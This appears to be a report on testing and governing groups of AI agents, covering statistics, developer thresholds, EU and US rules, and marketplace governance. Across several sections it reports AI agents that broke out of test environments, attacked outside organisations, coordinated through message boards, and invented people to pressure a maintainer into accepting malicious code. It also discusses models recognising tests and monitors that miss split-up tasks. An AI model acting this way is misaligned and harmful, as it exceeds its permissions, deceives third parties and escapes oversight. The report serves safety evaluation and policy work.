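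OpenAI has since started to rebuild its research environments with several independent layers of protection, so that a single flaw shouldn't be enough to allow an escape. It is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and centralising its response to incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, lists these measures alongside more alignment research.

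In new, preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and software from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good news for customers, but the overall risk also depends on the number of agents. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, there would still be a 70% chance of at least one attempt in 1,200 runs, and one success could be enough if other agents can reuse it.

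### AISI's runs leave traces for one another

Also in July 2026, AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which agents try to solve a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

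On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A review found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

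One of the agents also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and material it had set up. Later agents found and used them. None of these agents had broken out of its sandbox. Each run had its own virtual machine, but the agents could all reach the same websites on the public internet, which gave them a shared environment.

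As at OpenAI, some tasks looked impossible. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. That doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs also went beyond the limits even though they had the information they needed. The instructions also didn't forbid agents to use the internet in this way or to deceive people. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told not to do these things. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

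AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and a review of its test design, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. It describes this as the first phase of the work.

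### When separate runs are not separate

A shared environment can distort a test of individual ability. Suppose 100 agents attempt the same task one after another, and each has a 5% chance of solving it alone. The 20th agent is the first to succeed, and it posts the answer where half of the later agents find it. About 43 of the 100 agents will then succeed, so the suite will record a 43% success rate for a model that solves the task 5% of the time on its own.

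Interactions between agents also make failure rates less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 10% to 36%. But some agents used what others had left behind, and AISI found that most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. In the most extreme case, one run would have triggered the unauthorised actions in the other eight. That would count as one independent failure in 43 runs, with an interval of 0.1% to 12%. The actual degree of dependence may lie anywhere between these cases, and measuring it would require tracing which agents had read what.

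Even a weak correlation between agents can greatly reduce the evidence that a large group provides. By the formula for correlated runs, 1,200 agents whose behaviour has a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as ten independent agents. To learn how often groups fail, a tester therefore has to count each shared environment as one run, however many agents are in it.

Messages between runs contaminate a test of one model's ability, so evaluators have an obvious reason to discard those runs. But the messages may be the test's most important result if the aim is to measure what groups of agents do. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to build a message board or asked Mythos 5 to recruit partners, so these are observations of propensity, unlike results from party games.

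A suite can measure coordination between agents by recording four things separately: whether an agent left a message for others, whether another agent found it, whether that agent acted on it, and whether the action broke a rule. How often each happens shows where a control would help. If nearly every agent that finds a message acts on it, the priority is to keep messages from reaching other agents. If few do, a monitor may have time to catch the messages.

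### Closing the gaps

Testers can prevent runs from contaminating one another's scores by giving each run its own copy of every service and deleting everything afterwards. But agents that can't reach one another can't coordinate, so a suite made up only of isolated runs would miss the behaviour seen in both incidents. It's better to run the same tasks with some agents alone and others in several separate shared environments. Comparing the results shows what sharing adds, much as Colosseum's private channel did for pairs of agents.

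Shared test environments need to be well isolated from outside systems. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes voluntary US guidance from October on making sandboxes more secure. Testers also need to check the isolation, since they may wrongly believe it works. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched old test records for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by an initial scan and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

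Larger simulations let testers study the effects of scale and can reproduce dangerous behaviour without real victims. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A tester who suspects that a habit spreads could run groups of 10, 50 and 200 agents and see whether the number that adopt it jumps. This is expensive, and the tester has to include the right shared places where agents could communicate. Before May 2026, few people would have thought of a package service as one of them. A large simulation may also contain more clues that it isn't real.

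Testing an agent with varied partners can at least make surprises less likely. Conscium, a British company, is trying a version of this approach in a pilot backed by the UK government's venture fund for national security. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) explains that computer-controlled characters play the people an agent might meet at work, from a helpful colleague to someone trying to mislead it. A separate model scores the conversation, and reviewers can also read it. Testers can repeat a test after an update to see, for example, whether an agent that used to admit gaps in the evidence now guesses. The pilot will also examine whether monitoring can detect such changes once an agent is in use.

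The pilot addresses updates directly and unfamiliar partners to some extent. But its scripted or simulated people cannot recruit one another as a population of agents can, so success would be little evidence about the kind of coordination seen at OpenAI. The pilot has only just begun and has no results yet.

Some combinations will first occur in real use, however thorough the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from Mythos Preview that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main form of control, and it favours staged release with live monitoring. The insurer might begin with 3% of its claims, which would expose its agents to real partners while the harm from mistakes is still limited. However, a small first stage can miss the same problems as a small test. If a habit starts to spread at 200 agents, a month without problems at ten agents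 is weak evidence that it won't appear, so every large expansion needs its own period of close observation.

Monitoring has to cover the places that agents share. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail when somebody splits a harmful job among several. The insurer therefore has to watch the claim file and the repair budget as well as each agent's log. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. The two incidents also show that speed matters. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of an alert, while OpenAI's first alert about ExploitGym came more than two weeks before the attack ended.

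Waiting until release would be too late for model developers. OpenAI's first message board appeared during training, and the attack came mainly from a research model that the company did not intend to release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 12 October 2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes these as guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their models. AISI hopes the practices will later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to make them compulsory.

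GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving outside evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would assess the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, covering its monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the alignment of its models. An evaluator who tests only the finished model from outside cannot discover that agents in training are leaving one another notes. An embedded evaluator might discover this if they can read the logs or if someone at the company recognises the notes as worth reporting.

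## How do developers and deployers act on the results?

Developers and deployers can use a test result or a grade to decide whether to use a system at all, what its agents may do and who checks their work, which flaws to fix first, and when to test again. Deciding whether to use a system requires a fairly accurate failure rate, whereas prioritizing repairs only requires ranking the flaws in roughly the right order. So the insurer could have a grade that is good enough for planning repairs but too uncertain to justify letting its agents pay claims alone.

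### Group tests in system cards

The basic group tests that Anderson found in the Opus 5 system card measure only capability. Anthropic had teams of Opus 5 agents find obscure facts on the web and rebuild programs from their compiled versions. In the web search, a team of ten got 93.6% of the answers right, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. The team was about six times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget, but it cost more. These results help a customer decide whether a team is worth paying for, but the tests don't measure whether agents would cover up one another's mistakes.

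OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) examines propensity, drawing on what OpenAI learned from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first searched the model's written reasoning on very hard hacking tasks for speculation about contacting other agents. It then gave the model a browsing task without an internet connection but with a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access.

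| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Speculated about contacting other agents | 43% | under 4% |
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Astra seems much less likely than its predecessor to seek out other agents. But the message-board test involved no second agent, and the messages were there from the start, so it can't show whether two agents would set up a board themselves or encourage each other to go further. OpenAI also acknowledges that neither measurement covers contact between agents working for the same user in its coding software, although its staff had noticed such contact internally. For the insurer, this is the most important gap, because all its agents work for one owner.

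Anthropic may have started to report on group behaviour too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, lists a section called "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment tests. Anderson's August check of system cards presumably included Google's, but it predates the Gemini 4 models.

### Thresholds for one model

Astra is the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against misuse and with monitoring wherever customers let the model use tools. Anthropic also allows the release of a model that has passed a threshold if the necessary protections are in place. Reaching a threshold therefore leads to more protections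 but doesn't by itself prevent release, much as a higher tier in the ARC framework brings more controls.

Both companies describe their thresholds mainly in terms of what one model can do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a partial exception, because it is based on how much AI speeds up the company's progress, and many agents can contribute to that at once. If either company has a threshold for groups of agents, it did not visibly affect these releases. Such a threshold would have to specify how many agents there are, how they can communicate and how much computing power they can use, because a group may succeed at a task that a single copy of the model would fail. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by building on one another's findings.

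No developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release because of a group test. In the nearest example, Anthropic left some training out of Opus 4.8 after earlier models formed cartels in the Arena. Real incidents have had clearer effects. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. It also paused any work with Astra that didn't yet comply with its new safeguards.

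### What a failure rate costs

A company that uses agents has to decide what failure rate it can afford. In an invented example, a freight company has a team of agents that books 1,000 shipments a day, and each failed booking costs £20,000. If the company runs 300 independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so it could still have up to ten failed bookings a day and lose £200,000.

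| Clean independent runs | Failures a day could be as high as | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | £200,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | £60,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | £20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | £2,000 |

The bound is more cautious than a best estimate. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the best estimate after 300 runs without a failure would be 1/302, or about three failures a day.

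How many failures the company can accept depends on how much it gains from using the agents. If they save £30 per booking, or £30,000 a day, the savings exceed the cost of failures as long as the agents fail less than 1.5 times a day on average. The staff they replace also make mistakes. If staff get one booking in 2,000 wrong, their errors cost £10,000 a day, so the agents can fail up to twice a day before staff become the better option. About 1,500 test runs without a failure would be evidence that the agents stay within that limit.

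A test that allows no failures will sometimes reject a good team. A team that fails once in 10,000 bookings has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by the limit of one a day, but it would still fail a 3,000-run test 26% of the time. The company could instead decide in advance to accept up to one failure in about 4,700 runs. This gives the same upper bound on the failure rate and would reject the good team only 8% of the time.

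Limiting the damage can replace a lot of testing. If software keeps the loss from any one booking below £2,000, 300 clean runs are enough to limit the daily loss to £20,000. Without that limit, the company would need 3,000 clean runs. But the software has to enforce the limit on the whole team of agents. In EAIR's compensation test, agents with individual spending limits still broke the cap on the total.

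A condition can also help with one model and do little for another. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it), so the policy would do little to protect customer files at a company using Astra. Companies should therefore test their agents with the exact conditions they plan to impose.

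### Raising the stakes in stages

In their 2025 guide for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to live use, so that the harm a failure could do increases gradually. They don't consider any one method reliable enough alone, so they advise companies to combine simulations with data from real operation, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to break the system, and to become more confident as the results converge.

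ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, separates identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and serious it is, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The guide by Reid and colleagues leaves the last step to each organisation because it depends on what the agents do and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

The freight company could follow its simulations with a stage in which the agents only propose bookings, while staff still make them. Three days of this would produce 3,000 realistic runs at almost no risk. The runs would be far from independent, since bookings made in the same week share customers, routes and weather. Carriers' agents also can't react to an offer that nobody sends, so a failure that arises in negotiation wouldn't appear.

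Next, the agents might handle 3% of bookings, or 30 a day. Even if they failed 1% of the time, the company would lose an average of £6,000 a day, compared with £200,000 if they handled every booking. But 3,000 live bookings would take 100 days. By then, the carriers may have updated their agents, which would make the early bookings weaker evidence about the current system. The company may never reach certainty by waiting, so it makes sense to keep the loss limits when it expands.

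Some buyers may want a certificate before they deploy AI agents. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links the certification of agents to insurance. For a team of agents, a certificate is most useful if the tester used the same agents, permissions and shared files that the buyer will deploy. A certificate for one agent alone would not cover its interactions with the others. Underwriters also have reason to consider agents as a group, because if a hundred of their customers use agents built on the same model, a single flaw could lead to a hundred claims in the same week.

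### Which flaw to fix first

Severity bands don't specify what staff should do, and seven of OWASP's ten example flaws are in the top band. Security teams can instead use a decision tree, Carnegie Mellon University's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It replaces the score with a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much it could harm the public. Each combination of answers leads to an action. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, the least urgent outcome is "track", which means fixing the flaw in a routine update. The most urgent is "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior managers.

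An insurer could use AIVSS to decide which flaws deserve attention and then apply a small tree of its own:

| Can an outsider trigger it? | Can another agent act on the result before a check? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | remove the permission today |
| yes | no | fix within a week |
| no | yes | add a check within a month |
| no | no | fix in the next update |

A prompt injection flaw in the document reader belongs in the top row, because the cost agent uses the document reader's output. A flaw with the same score can be fixed later if only someone who already has access to the software can exploit it.

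Group tests help with the second question because they show whether later agents catch an error. The answer is rarely a clear yes or no. In EAIR's sales test, later steps caught about 63% of the false statements, and the insurer would have to decide whether that counts as a check. It probably shouldn't count as one for irreversible payments.

### When to test again

The insurer would have reason to repeat its tests after changing a model, adding a tool, connecting an outside agent or greatly increasing the number of agents. It should also test on a fixed schedule, because outside agents may change without notice.

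A worse score can also trigger action, but small changes are often noise. Suppose the team fails twice in 300 runs before an update and five times in 300 runs after it. If the update made no difference, the new version would still have at least five of the seven failures 23% of the time. Running more tests before undoing the update would be sensible, unless one of the new failures is serious in itself.

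Incidents can change a grade even if no test score changes. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, which it attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that month.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the reasoning behind the new rating. It claims that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Anderson considers the assessment of present risks broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates how many agents in a shared environment could fail together. If so, an estimate based on one agent's failure would be far too small.

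### When developers grade their own models

Developers do much of the testing of their own models, and they have a financial interest in passing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the tests on Opus 5 itself. A developer can make its judgement easier to trust by stating beforehand what result would change its decision. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but asks what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, experts worked with the model on research reports, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cut-off, readers can't tell whether a score of 5 would have crossed the threshold.

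Developers also choose what to report. According to Anthropic's analysis of model internals, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed behaviour. The effect may be hard to measure, but without an estimate nobody can correct the audit scores for it.

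A developer can also tune a system to a test without meaning to. If a team tries 20 versions of a defence on the same 100 cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 53% chance that at least one version will fail no more than once. If the team picks that version and reports its score, it will claim a failure rate of 1% or less for a defence that is no better than the other 19. Testing the chosen version on new cases would correct this.

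OpenAI took some precautions of this kind with Astra. It built several of its alignment tests after training had finished, and half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. However, it designed these prompts to make its earlier models fail, which exaggerates Astra's improvement over them. For example, an old and a new model might be equally safe, each failing a random 10% of prompts. If the tester keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one about 10%.

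A system that passes a test may still misbehave in real use, so a pass alone isn't enough reason to deploy it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a nearby service. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit in real use, and AISI's results support that caution. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

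A customer who saw only OpenAI's result might have given Astra internet access and vague instructions. AISI's result suggests a condition that is easy to meet, stating the limits clearly, but two failures in 500 are too many to rely on instructions alone. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it's unclear how much this affected its actions.

Outside testers are valuable because they look for failures that the developer didn't think of, but the developer usually decides how much time and access they get. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had three days to test Astra. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

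Keeping test items private makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 models on tests whose items are kept secret so that they stay out of training data. The company, which sells testing tools, also holds public competitions to find new attacks. Because the test items are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Gray Swan reports results for each model separately, and none of its nine risk areas is specifically about groups of agents.

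An insurer can fill part of that gap by writing its own test claims, which the suppliers of its agents never see, and running them on the assembled team. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch should then compare the result with a limit set in advance. The insurer would need to replace some of the claims after each round, because a supplier that learns which ones its agent failed can fix those cases and leave the underlying weakness in place.

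## What do governments ask for, and who is responsible when agents have different owners?

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States expressly requires a company to test how agents behave together. Most official rules for advanced AI apply to a single model or to the company that develops it, and the guidance that covers groups of agents is voluntary. The gap is most serious when agents have different owners, because there may be nobody who can test or stop the whole system.

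### Rules written for a single model

The EU AI Act is strictest with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most advanced models. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to "perform model evaluation", including "adversarial testing of the model", but doesn't mention testing several models or agents together.

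Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission promotes as a way to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models "and not AI systems", but its list of possible sources of risk includes "colluding" and "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI models or systems. Hammond and colleagues describe the same three group failures.

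A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider collusion when it identifies risks. It is less clear whether the developer also has to test for collusion, because the code requires full evaluations only for systemic risks. Four risks always count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Agents that break into companies together could fall under cyberattacks, but agents that collude on repair prices for a few garages would probably fall under none of the four.

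The best argument that the code requires group tests comes from its rules on method. Evaluations must at least "match the expected use context" of the model, including similar software and tools. If a developer sells a model to run in teams of subagents, a test of one copy doesn't match that use. This reading seems reasonable, but it isn't explicit in the code. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could settle the question by adopting it.

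The code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have relied on other evaluations to meet the code.

Three US states also regulate the developers of advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but the company chooses the tests. To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's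 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the three state laws sets out a test for interacting agents. The audits could still help, but only if a developer's framework promises group tests, because an auditor may then check that they took place.

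The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends measuring an AI system's performance under conditions similar to those in which it will run. A team of agents is an AI system, so a company that follows this advice would test the team. But the framework is older than today's agents and gives no method for testing them in groups.

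Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, has published guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agentic system as one or more agents, so its advice to "test agents for baseline safety and reliability" before deployment also covers teams of agents. The May 2026 version added systemic and multi-agent risks and recommends releasing agents gradually because companies can't anticipate every risk. IMDA is also developing separate guidelines for testing agentic applications, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

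### A legal class is not a test result

In its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), even if nobody has tested the model. The Act classifies many applications by their purpose instead. An agent that sets prices for people's health insurance is "high-risk" because of that use, regardless of how often it gets the prices wrong.

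The legal class determines what duties a company has, while a tested grade is evidence of how the system behaves. An update can change the grade without changing the class. If a company starts using the same agent for a regulated purpose, the agent's legal class changes even though its test scores stay the same.

Classifying models by training compute also doesn't account for how many agents a company runs. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train stays below the EU's threshold whether its owner runs one copy or 10,000, although only the 10,000 copies could overload a queue or spread bad behavior from one agent to another.

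The threshold may also become a poor guide to which models are most advanced. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or use other measures, such as capability.

The code combines a legal category with grades based on testing. The law decides which models the code covers. Each developer then defines measurable risk tiers, mainly by capability, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Because developers define their own tiers, two models in the second tier at different companies may not be equally risky.

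### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The EU may soon have to decide how far its rules cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents first coordinated.

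The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Office's first requests to developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also listed external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

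On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or delay them until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information from the companies and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law.

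The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

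The text also gives the Commission some support. According to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

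One way to reconcile the clauses is to read them as requiring developers to assess the risks of developing any model they sell in the EU, while exempting models that never reach the market. On that reading, the Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than over the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The official's approach would cover both models, but if two developers ran the same unsafe test, only the one whose agents escaped would face enforcement. Developers would therefore have good reason to contain their tests, but little reason to look for coordination between agents during them. If OpenAI's agents had built their message board but never reached the internet, the Act would not have applied.

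California's SB 53 is clearer on this point. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but it lets the developer choose the tests.

### One purchasing agent, three kinds of governance

Laws about models don't settle who is responsible for agents once companies use them. Reid and colleagues address this in their study for the Australian government, whose three governance tiers depend on the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Suppose a hotel chain has an agent that buys towels:

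| Governance | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Where the agent gets towels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | one organisation | knowing where every agent came from | the chain's own warehouses, which its other agents manage |
| Federated | several organisations by agreement, or a platform | the shared rules and whoever runs them | a marketplace with other companies' agents |
| Open | no central authority | checks on each interaction, or no trust at all | any seller's agent on the internet |

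The hotel chain moves from one tier to the next by choosing where to use the agent, even if the agent stays the same. Each tier has the risks of the one before, plus new ones.

The chain can run all its own agents together on invented orders, read every log and stop any agent. This lets it test for miscoordination, for example by counting how often the stock agent and the purchasing agent both order the same towels. It can also fix the problems it finds, and it alone is responsible for failures between its agents. If an outside supplier runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the chain and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent. The chain can change the agent's permissions but may need the supplier to fix a fault in the model, so their contract should state who tests each update.

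On the marketplace, the chain can still test its purchasing agent with stand-ins for the sellers, but it can't read the real sellers' instructions or make their agents take part in a test. The marketplace operator can require sellers to share their agents' instructions and let the agents be tested as a condition of entry. In an *admission test*, the operator would put each new agent in a copy of the market with a sample of existing agents, and look for broken promises, attempts to manipulate other agents, or prices that rise above the competitive level.

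The marketplace operator must keep testing agents after admitting them, because agents change. If 200 agents trade on the marketplace and ten of them are updated in one week, 1,945 pairs contain at least one changed agent. Testing each pair 30 times would take 58,350 runs, so the operator would have to test a sample, giving priority to the busiest agents and those with the most freedom to act. It would also need proof that the agent trading today is the version it tested.

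An operator may not want to find every problem. Suppose it takes a 5% commission and the hotel chain buys 10,000 towels. The operator earns €4,000 if the towels sell for €8 each, but €5,000 if the sellers' agents keep the price at €10 and the chain buys the same number. The operator has good reason to remove sellers that don't deliver, since they drive buyers away, but less reason to test for high prices. An outside body could set the part of the admission test that covers collusion.

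Failures on the marketplace can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and limits, but they note that some failures have no single origin. If 12 sellers' agents keep the price of towels at €10 by watching one another's public prices, each owner can truthfully say that its agent never agreed to anything. Matching public prices may be legal, because EU and US competition law generally prohibits it only when sellers agree or coordinate in some way.

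The marketplace's rules could fill part of that gap. They could make each owner liable for contracts its agent breaks, require all owners to keep logs, and let the operator slow price changes or suspend agents even when it can't show which one started the problem. The operator would need that power because no seller can end the pattern alone without risking sales, and the hotel chain can only take its business elsewhere.

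On the open internet, no operator can run an admission test or suspend a seller. Reid and colleagues make distrust the default there, so the chain should contain and verify every interaction. It could cap each payment, release money only after delivery and test whether its agent falls for fake sellers. These precautions are sensible, but the test only measures how well one agent copes with others. Nobody can put all the internet's agents in one test, so the chain can't find out in advance how they will behave as a group.

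Some protection could come from what Reid and colleagues call *polycentric governance*, in which many participants voluntarily adopt shared standards and build public infrastructure to support them. For example, sellers could sign their agents' messages with a verifiable identity. The hotel chain could then refuse unsigned offers and trace the owner of an agent that cheated it. But an agent's owner can ignore a voluntary standard, and agents with honest owners and verified identities can still trigger a failure together.

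### Who else could test, and with what access

Public institutes could run simulations that are too large or too sensitive for one company, such as a market with agents built on competing developers' newest models. To do this before release, they need access to the models. Britain's AISI has experienced testers but cannot legally compel companies to share anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but Parliament would have to pass a law to guarantee that access.

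The EU has the legal power to evaluate AI models but is still building the capacity to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Before the act took effect, Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter had supported a call for 100. In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* announced plans to expand evaluation capacity by 2027, especially in cybersecurity.

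Even with more staff, the AI Office could examine only part of the problem, because its evaluation powers apply to general-purpose models. Its experts could presumably run several copies of a model together, but the agents in the hotel chain's marketplace have their own instructions, tools and memories, which affect how the group behaves.

Private testers could do some of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms, especially those that work on critical infrastructure, and that the UK's accreditation service certify firms that meet them. A marketplace operator could hire a certified firm to run its admission tests. The firm would be more credible if the operator couldn't replace it for reporting bad results.

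A body that collects incident reports could find failures that no test anticipated. Suppose a trick by sellers' agents succeeds in one purchase out of 2,000. A company that makes 100 purchases a month would see it about once every 20 months and might dismiss it as a clerical error. If 500 such companies pooled their reports, the body would receive about 25 cases a month and could spot the pattern. The US state laws only require the developers they cover to report critical safety incidents, so companies wouldn't have to report small losses like these.

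Incident data would also let researchers check whether test scores predict real harm. But companies may hide mistakes if a report can be used against them in court. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A wider scheme for agents would probably need similar protection, along with a common format for recording which agents interacted and what they shared.

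### Should governments make group tests mandatory?

The case for legally requiring tests is strongest when the company that could run them doesn't bear the losses from a failure. If sellers' agents keep prices high, the sellers gain and the hotel chain pays more. If a developer's agents attack another company's servers, the victim bears much of the damage. A requirement would also stop careful companies from losing business to rivals that skip the tests.

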